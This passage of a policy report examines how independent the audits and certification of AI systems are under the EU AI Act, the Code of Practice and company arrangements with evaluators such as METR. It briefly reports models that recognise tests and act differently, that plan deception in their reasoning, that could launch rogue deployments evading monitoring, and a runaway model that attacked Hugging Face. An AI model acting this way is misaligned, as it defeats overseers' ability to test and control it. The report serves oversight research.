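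The AI Act does not appear to require a notified body to separate its certification decisions from its assessments, although EU law on medical devices does. International standards could extend the same rule to other AI systems.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), because standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements for sensitive uses such as face recognition will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts from 2 August 2028. The rules for notified bodies themselves have applied since August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 31*, so organisations can seek designation as notified bodies before any company has to use one.

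### Which systems need a notified body?

Under the Act, a *provider* is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The Act lists eight areas of sensitive use, including policing, education, hiring and biometrics (recognising or classifying people by their physical features or behaviour). Under *Article 43* (European Commission), providers assess their own systems in every area except biometrics.

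*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (SpringLex) lists only three steps for this self-assessment. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares the AI system's technical documents with those requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documents describe. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could give the whole assessment to one employee.

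The provider of a biometric system can also assess it alone, but only if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has recognised by publishing a reference to them, and common specifications are requirements that the Commission adopts itself. If neither exists by December 2027, every new biometric system will need an outside assessment.

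The provider may choose any notified body, unless the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution. In those cases, a public authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body.

For AI in a regulated product, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The Digital Omnibus explains that adding an AI safety component does not by itself mean that a notified body must assess the product. If the product's law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

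| What is under assessment | Who assesses it | Who decides | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric system | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the standards | The same organisation | From 2 December 2027 |
| System for hiring, education or another listed use | The provider | The provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a regulated product | Depends on the law on that product | Depends on the law on that product | From 2 August 2028 |
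| One of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer, with outside evaluators if it follows the EU's code of practice | The developer | Since 2 August 2025 |

### How independent must a notified body be?

*Article 31* (European Commission) requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of any other company with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that might conflict with their independence.

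These rules seem stricter than ISO/IEC 17065 in at least one respect. That standard allows a certifier's sister company to make the certified product if certain staff are kept apart. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, which seems hard to reconcile with such an arrangement.

A notified body must also have procedures that safeguard impartiality, and its division of responsibilities and reporting lines must give confidence in its results. The national authority that designates notified bodies could reasonably ask, on these grounds, that someone other than the evaluator make the certification decision. But a body might persuade the authority that other precautions were enough.

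Some organisations are already notified bodies under product laws, such as those on lifts or medical devices. The Digital Omnibus lets them assess the AI in these products for a limited period if an authority has checked them against four of Article 31's twelve paragraphs. These four cover independence, conflicts of interest, integrity and competence. The check does not have to include the paragraphs on impartiality procedures and reporting lines. The organisations must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product requirements take effect, so the missing checks should matter little if the authorities process the applications on time.

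### Must someone else take the decision?

Article 31 has no rule about who inside a notified body makes the decision. Neither does *Annex VII* (European Commission), which describes how a notified body assesses a biometric system. The body must examine the evidence and give reasons for its decision, but the same person could examine the evidence and make the decision.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices is more explicit. It requires a *final review* before each certification decision, and the people who review and decide must be different from those who did the assessment. They check that the reports are complete and that no unresolved nonconformity prevents certification. Those with overall responsibility for final reviews and decisions must be employees of the notified body, whereas ISO/IEC 17065 also accepts people on contract.

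This rule also covers AI in medical devices, because its providers follow the medical-device procedure. A notified body might assess both software that looks for tumours in scans and software that recognises emotions in callers' voices. Someone who did not assess the tumour software must decide on its certificate, but the AI Act sets no such condition for the emotion software.

The separation rule in ISO/IEC 17065 could still apply to the assessment of the emotion software through *Article 32 Presumption of Conformity with Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies* (Mishcon de Reya). If a body shows that it meets the relevant harmonised standards, authorities must presume that it complies with Article 31, as far as the standards cover that article's requirements. The Commission would first have to publish a reference to ISO/IEC 17065, or to the relevant parts of it, for this purpose. A body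 that relied on the standard's rules for certification decisions would then have to keep its evaluators out of those decisions.

Even then, the standard would be optional. A body could show in another way that it complied with Article 31, and failing to meet the standard would not in itself break the law.

More specific guidance may follow. A European technical report discusses how ISO/IEC 17065 could apply to outside certification of high-risk AI, according to iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, describes a forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, that should help notified bodies apply Annex VII. The standard will cover the roles of the provider and the assessor, so a requirement for a separate decision-maker would fit well there.

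### What can a notified body examine?

Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. The provider prepares most of this material, but the body can also get full access, which can be remote, to the data used to train, validate and test the system, where this is relevant and necessary for the assessment.

The body can also require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

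The body can see the trained model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if every other reasonable way of checking the system has proved insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and laws on trade secrets still apply. This restriction should not stop the body from using the system to test how it behaves, since it could hardly run its own tests otherwise.

These powers are most useful to an assessor who already suspects something. If the file on an AI system were as convincing as the one on PIP's breast implants, a notified body might accept the provider's tests and would then have no duty to run its own.

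If the notified body refuses a certificate, it must explain why in detail. If the training data are at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The provider must also declare in each application that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it cannot openly apply to several at once and use the most favourable answer.

After the body grants a certificate, the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. The body also audits the provider's quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again during these audits.

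### When a model developer sells a high-risk system

A frontier developer could need an outside assessment if it built an emotion-recognition system on its own model. The Digital Omnibus makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, responsible for that assessment. The developer applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, but the developer pays it directly. The Commission can withdraw the task if the body does it badly.

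It is unclear who would make the final decision. The Commission might leave the whole process to the notified body, or it might ask the body for an assessment and have the AI Office decide. The second arrangement would separate evaluation from decision more fully than ISO/IEC 17065 does, because different organisations would carry them out.

Few systems are likely to take this route. Most other sensitive uses do not need an outside assessment, and the AI Office is not responsible for AI in regulated products.

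A certificate for the emotion-recognition system would also not cover the model it is built on. The Omnibus lists the types of AI that a notified body can seek designation to assess. The list includes systems based on general-purpose models, but not the models themselves.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could cause harm across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes in detail how they can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of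 compliance.

A developer that signs the Code agrees to have both its own staff and independent external evaluators test its models for systemic risks. The external evaluators must have expertise in the risk being tested and experience in testing models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive.

The developer must give the evaluators enough access, information, computing power and time. Access can include the model's internal calculations and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Without the evaluators' permission, the developer may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs, which makes it harder to adjust the model to their tests.

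A developer can go without external evaluators if it searches early and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It could search, for example, through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it goes without external evaluators, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer also does not need external evaluators for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference. Broadly, the new model must not score materially higher on relevant simple benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect a material increase in the risk. The developer makes this comparison itself and justifies it to the AI Office. A model more capable than all its predecessors should rarely qualify, but a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might.

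While experts were still drafting the Code, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that developers should be exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They compared relying on internal tests to letting developers write and grade their own exams. The final Code has a similar search provision but also exempts similarly safe models. Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office to set up an accreditation scheme for evaluators, but the Code's list of qualifications does not include accreditation.

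Under the Code, the developer decides whether to release the model, not the external evaluators. The developer sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must send the AI Office a report that explains how it made the decision and whether the evaluators influenced it. It must also attach any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office normally receives these documents by the time of release, but the developer does not have to wait for its approval.

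The Code encourages some separation inside the developer. One way to meet its rules on responsibility is to assign the monitoring of systemic risks to an executive who is not in charge of research or product development. This executive would have less reason to favour a quick release, but would still work for the developer.

After release, the developer must give other external evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similarly safe or safer. These evaluators can publish their findings, and the developer may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The evaluators may therefore publicly contradict the developer's decision, but only once customers are using the model.

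### The Commission's power to test models itself

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without an invitation from its developer. *Article 92* (European Commission) allows this when documents and other information are not enough to show whether the developer has complied with the Act. The AI Office can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel on AI. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

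More detailed rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's parameters, its source code and the computers it runs on. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission does with the model.

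The Commission is in a much stronger position than a notified body under Annex VII, because it does not have to try every other method before asking for a model's parameters. Its access must still be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider their contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

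If outside experts run the tests, the evaluation is separate from the decision, because the Commission decides whether the developer has broken the law. The Commission does not depend on the developer's fees, and it can act on the test results. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

However, Article 92 does not require the Commission to use outside experts. If AI Office staff test a model themselves, the article does not prevent the same officials from preparing the decision. The Commission also does not have to evaluate every model, so a developer could release one that nobody at the AI Office had tested.

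## Can an audit be independent when the developer supplies the model and the test data?

Such an audit can be only partly independent. The European Commission can order a developer to hand over a model, but almost everyone else who tests frontier models needs the developer's cooperation. An evaluator who owns no shares in the company can still depend on it for the model, the records, some of the test data, enough time and sometimes permission to publish.

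Evaluators have obtained better terms since 2025, mainly on access and publication. A separate decision-maker also benefits, because that person works from the evaluator's file. If the developer keeps something out of the file, neither can judge it.

### Is the tested model the one that customers use?

When BSI tests a smoke alarm, it has the physical alarm and can later take another from the production line. Outside evaluators usually send text to an AI model over the internet and get text back, and they cannot see which model produced the answer.

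The developer may also change the model after the test by training it further, adding filters or standing instructions, or limiting the computing power it uses for each answer. Some of these changes are improvements, but the test results may then describe a version that customers never use. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4, for example, concerned an early version that Anthropic trained further before release.

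In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it ranked second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement had described the tuned version as experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

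An evaluator can guard against changes to the model between testing and release by asking for a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the file of parameters. Changing a single parameter changes the code, so the evaluator can compare the code from the test with the code at release. However, a matching code does not prove that the company's servers run that file, and it does not reveal changes to filters or instructions.

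After the model is released, the evaluator should open an ordinary customer account and repeat a random selection of the tests, much as engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. This works only for tests run with the model's safeguards on, since customers cannot switch them off.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. A certificate could lapse, for example, when the developer retrains the model or removes a filter.

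### From answers to internal records

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can show that the model does something dangerous, but cannot easily show that it never does, because a question the evaluator didn't ask might have produced a dangerous answer. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. An evaluator who can read the raw text may notice that a model recognised a test or planned to mislead someone. Each further kind of access fills some gaps and leaves others:

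| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | How the model behaves on the evaluator's questions | Why it behaves that way |
| Raw reasoning | Whether it noticed a test or planned to deceive | Any reasoning it does not write down |
| A version without safeguards | What it could do for someone who got round the filters | How well the filters work |
| Internal records and staff | How the developer trains, tests and uses its models | Anything nobody recorded or the evaluator did not ask about |

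METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but thought they could not make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR could hardly have judged that robustness from the models' answers alone, because it depended partly on how closely each company watched its agents.

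Other reviews have relied on much less information. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied solely on the internal version of that report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A review like this can expose a weak argument but is unlikely to reveal an incident the company left out.

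A different team at METR examined another part of the same report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and received extensive internal data. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up this research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

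METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A decision-maker who had read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

Even when an evaluator has extensive access, company staff usually choose and explain the evidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. An evaluator can check these sources for contradictions, but they all come from the same company.

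Raw logs are harder for a company to shape if it hands over all of them. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR read thousands of log entries when it helped investigate a runaway OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

By mid-October 2026, Anthropic had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

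A month earlier, Anthropic had written in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

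This arrangement should make it harder to hide a fault by choosing what evidence to show, because evaluators who can search the company's systems don't have to rely on an employee to pick the right document. They may also hear about problems that nobody wrote down. But six people cannot read everything a company of Anthropic's size produces, so they still have to know where to look.

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That depends largely on what happens after a bad finding. METR can publish the finding and the public can react, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.

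Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, firmly answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

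The point about authority is correct, although Anthropic would be heavily criticized for ending an arrangement it had announced so publicly. The effect of the social ties is harder to assess. An evaluator with friends at the company may learn more from them, but may also find it harder to write that they made a serious mistake.

METR says that AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), which it uses in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Read strictly, Anthropic's criterion on operational dependence might exclude METR, though free tokens are a small dependence if METR could buy its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work but does pay Accenture.

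### When a developer refuses access

A developer can also turn an evaluator away. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review frontier AI. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) later described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the institute its new models. Access did not end altogether, since the institute published tests of two OpenAI models on 1 December.

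A smaller evaluator would have even less bargaining power than the institute, which is part of a government and has a strong technical reputation. Researchers who test models without an invitation also risk violating developers' terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged them. It recommended a "safe harbour", a legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

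Certification could help here, because a certifier can make access a condition of the certificate. This gives the certifier little power unless customers, insurers or regulators want the certificate. A legal right to evidence is stronger. For example, the EU's AI Act lets a notified body require more tests, although the Act restricts access to a model's parameters.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with equally favourable conclusions may rest on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

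- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also assess risks across the company.
- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still fewer assumptions for granted and to examine more of the company's systems and processes.
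- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers start with AAL-1 and that the most advanced aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research to make them so. If they are right, no auditor can currently rule out significant deception by a frontier developer.

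Many contributors to the proposal belong to organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. These organisations would probably benefit from more demand for audits. But admitting that current audits reach only the lowest level was hardly in their interest, so that admission seems credible.

The assurance levels describe how auditors obtain evidence and how much of it they check. An AAL-1 audit would stay at AAL-1 even if someone outside the audit team approved its conclusion. Buyers could judge much better how far to trust a certificate if it stated both the assurance level and who made the certification decision.

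### Who has seen the test?

An AI model can learn to pass a test if its developer includes the questions and answers in the training data. The model may then score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A developer can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by comparing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, the developer may want a low score rather than a high one. If it knew which questions an evaluator would ask about biological weapons, it could train the model to refuse those questions while still answering similar ones.

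The best-known dispute over access to test data concerns FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced it in November 2024 and emphasised that the problems were new and unpublished, so models could not have learned the answers from the internet. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%.

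Around the time of the o3 announcement, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Besiroglu said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to tell contributors sooner.

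OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems for that test.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model also differed from the December version. Outsiders could not tell how much each of these contributed to the difference in scores, which does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

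Suppose a separate decision-maker had received the December result in a certification file. The file might have contained a high score on a respected benchmark and a description of the problems as unpublished, and nothing in it would have looked wrong. To question the test's independence, the decision-maker would have needed to know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could read most of the answers.

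Evaluators can write their own tests and keep some of the questions secret. But the developer may still see the questions when evaluators send them to a model on its servers, so evaluators also need a promise that nobody will store or study them. The EU's code of practice includes this protection. Without it, evaluators have to treat every question as public after using it and keep writing new ones, which is expensive.

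Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures instead of only checking those the company chose. Otherwise, a developer could share a sound test that misses its model's worst weakness.

### When can a certifier rely on earlier results?

A developer usually has its own test results before it approaches a certifier. Under clause 7.4.5 of ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier that takes responsibility for those results must also make sure that whoever produced them meets the requirements for an outsourced evaluator. For laboratory tests, those requirements usually come from ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories.

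For example, a developer might test in March whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, then apply for a certificate in June. The certifier could use the March results without repeating the tests if the developer's test team met the relevant requirements and the certifier was willing to take responsibility for the results. A cautious certifier would still repeat at least some of the tests, because it had no control over how the team worked in March.

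There is an exception when a certification scheme specifies that the evaluation takes place before the client applies. ANAB, which accredits certifiers in the United States, says in its *PRODUCT CERTIFICATION ACCREDITATION PROGRAM* that none of clause 7.4 then applies, because the certifier is not responsible for an evaluation that the scheme has placed outside the certification process. The certifier therefore has no duty under clause 7.4.5 to check whether the evaluators were competent.

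The certifier must still review the evidence. ANAB requires the reviewer to have full information about the evaluation and its results, and does not accept an existing certificate in place of that information. A certifier of AI models therefore could not base its review on a developer's one-page summary, even under a scheme with this exception. However, having full information about a badly designed test would not correct the design.

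ANAB's reading could also weaken the rule that people involved in the evaluation can't review its results or make the certification decision. Under that reading, someone counts as involved only if they did evaluation work within "the process starting with the application". A person who tested the model in March, before a June application, might then be free to review the results and make the decision. The standard's general rules on impartiality should prevent this, but the owner of a scheme for frontier AI would be wise to forbid it explicitly.

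### How much time do evaluators get?

Evaluators need time to find out what a model can do. They may have to try many ways of phrasing a request, give the model suitable software tools, and work out whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was faulty. With too little time, they tend to underestimate the model, and a favourable report on its dangerous abilities may only mean that they ran out of time.

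In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check o3 before its planned release. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

METR had somewhat longer with o3, but still described its evaluation as quick and expected that more effort would have got better performance out of the model. A decision-maker could miss the importance of such a caveat if the file also contained a long table of precise scores.

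A certifier could set a minimum period for its tests, as the EU's code does when it treats 20 business days as appropriate for most of them, and refuse to reach a conclusion if the developer allowed less. The developer would then have to choose between releasing later and releasing without a certificate, which would matter more to the developer than a critical sentence in a report. Embedded evaluators should need less time at the end, since they can study a model while the developer is still training it.

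### Who can edit or block the report?

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had removed: details of an "assurance checklist" (a set of statements about the model that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not meant to serve as formal oversight.

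The four companies in METR's 2026 pilot had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement. But they could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and they could leave without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. A company that disliked its private results could therefore have withdrawn, and readers might never have known that METR had assessed it.

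METR also described a subtler influence, which comes from its reliance on good working relationships with companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is normally good practice. However, an evaluator in this position could easily demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise.

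Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which METR published on 20 October 2026 under terms agreed earlier. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led only to small clarifications and an improvement in method.

The new terms for the embedded team are better. Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how it builds its models. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a useful check because readers can learn that METR objected even if they cannot see the missing passage.

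These terms may not apply to every evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both publicly supported editorial independence in September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic admitted it approves reports from new evaluators. An evaluator less established than METR may therefore have to accept worse terms.

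Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks confidential assessments have a deeper problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers report results on tests of good behaviour, but their models may simply have learned to do well on those tests. If so, an auditor has no reliable standard to apply, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one.

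This is a good reason to publish as much as possible. But confidential audits can still be useful, since an auditor can check plain facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

Unlike the public, a certification decision-maker can read the full report before the developer redacts it. Under the Illinois law, even the state receives a redacted copy. Redactions would still make it harder for outsiders to judge how well the decision-maker had done the job.

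### Security and trade secrets

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and other information, such as how much computing power it uses in training, is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters, developers also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a competitor.

Attackers can target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a digital key to publicly available models and used it to run up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

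Some confidentiality protections interfere very little with the evaluation. METR (2026) explained in February that only the researchers working on a model can see its output, and that staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

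Other protections would do more damage. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having company employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. An employee might well hesitate to describe a safety problem while another employee is watching. Barring simultaneous work is more reasonable, but it would strain a small profession and make it harder to compare companies.

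The hardest cases are those where a trade secret is also evidence about risk. If a developer used ten times as much computing power to train its new model as its last one, competitors would like to know, and so would an evaluator judging whether the old test results still apply. A good compromise is to let the evaluator see the figure and publish only the conclusion. Withholding the figure from the evaluator too would protect it slightly better, but the evaluator would then have to guess it to reach a conclusion.

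### What a second judge cannot correct

Invented numbers can illustrate why access can matter more than a separate decision. Suppose 400 models fail a certification scheme's requirements. For 100 of them (25%), the evidence the developer selects completely hides the fault. The other 300 files contain evidence of the fault, but the evaluator misses it in 90 (30%). If the evaluator also makes the certification decision, 190 of the 400 models (47.5%) wrongly receive a certificate.

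| Arrangement | Fault hidden from everyone | Fault visible but missed | Wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 100 | 90 | 190 (47.5%) |
| Decision-maker catches half the evaluator's misses | 100 | 45 | 145 (36.25%) |
| Perfect decision-maker | 100 | 0 | 100 (25%) |
| Better access, evaluator alone | 20 | 114 | 134 (33.5%) |
| Better access, and a decision-maker who catches half | 20 | 57 | 77 (19.25%) |

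In the last two rows, better access reduces the share of hidden faults from 25% to 5%. The evaluator misses more faults in total because there are more to find, but far fewer models pass.

In general, if *h* is the share of faults that the evidence hides, *m* the share of visible faults that the evaluator misses, and *c* the share of those misses that the decision-maker catches, the share of faulty models that pass is:

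*h* + (1 − *h*) × *m* × (1 − *c*)

Even with a perfect decision-maker (*c* = 1), the result is still *h*, because a second judge cannot correct for evidence that neither person has seen. In this example, the decision-maker would have to catch about 62% of the evaluator's misses to match the effect of better access alone.

The comparison depends on numbers that nobody has measured for frontier AI. If developers hid very few faults, a second judge would do more good than better access. The example also assumes that the evaluator recognises newly visible faults as reliably as the others, but the faults that are easiest to hide may also be the hardest to recognise. If the evaluator missed more than about 44% of the 80 newly visible faults, a decision-maker who caught half of the original misses would help more than better access.

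The example also ignores compliant models that fail by mistake and any extra care the evaluator takes because someone will check the work. Its most important assumption is that the decision-maker accepts the file as it is. A decision-maker who noticed a missing test and refused to decide until the evaluator had run it could uncover some of the hidden faults. To do this, the decision-maker would need to know what a complete file should contain, and the certifier would need the power to get the missing evidence from the developer.

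## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditor?

Evidence from other industries suggests that a developer should not choose and pay its own auditor, but nobody has shown which alternative would work best for frontier AI. The main candidates are government-licensed private verifiers, insurers, an overseer of auditors, a common fund that assigns the work, and public bodies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend any way of paying auditors because there was so little evidence on the options, and called for progress by the end of the year. Meanwhile, the companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors themselves by 31 December.

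### The certifier's interest in its client

A separate decision-maker is still employed by a certifier that the client pays. If the decision-maker refuses certification, the certifier could lose several years of surveillance and renewal fees. Everyone in a small firm knows this without a manager mentioning it.

The pressure grows with the client's share of the certifier's income. According to Brundage and colleagues, other professions typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A certifier whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. A higher threshold would be practical, but it would leave the certifier just as dependent on each client.

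An auditor's conflict of interest is worse when it also sells the client other services. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An honest audit would have put both sums at risk, and Andersen was also auditing work it had helped to design. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certification bodies from consulting for their clients. Applied to Andersen, that rule would have removed the consulting fees but not the audit fees.

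A developer that is refused a certificate can also try another certifier. Suppose, for illustration, that each certifier has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a faulty model, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try three certifiers in turn has a 49% chance of getting a faulty model certified. If separating the certification decision from the evaluation halved each certifier's error rate to 10%, the chance would fall to 27%. That is still higher than the 20% chance with one assigned certifier and no separation. A real developer could improve its chances further by starting with the most lenient certifier.

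*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If one rating agency refused to give a bank's securities the top rating, the bank went to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market.

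### Licensed verifiers that compete

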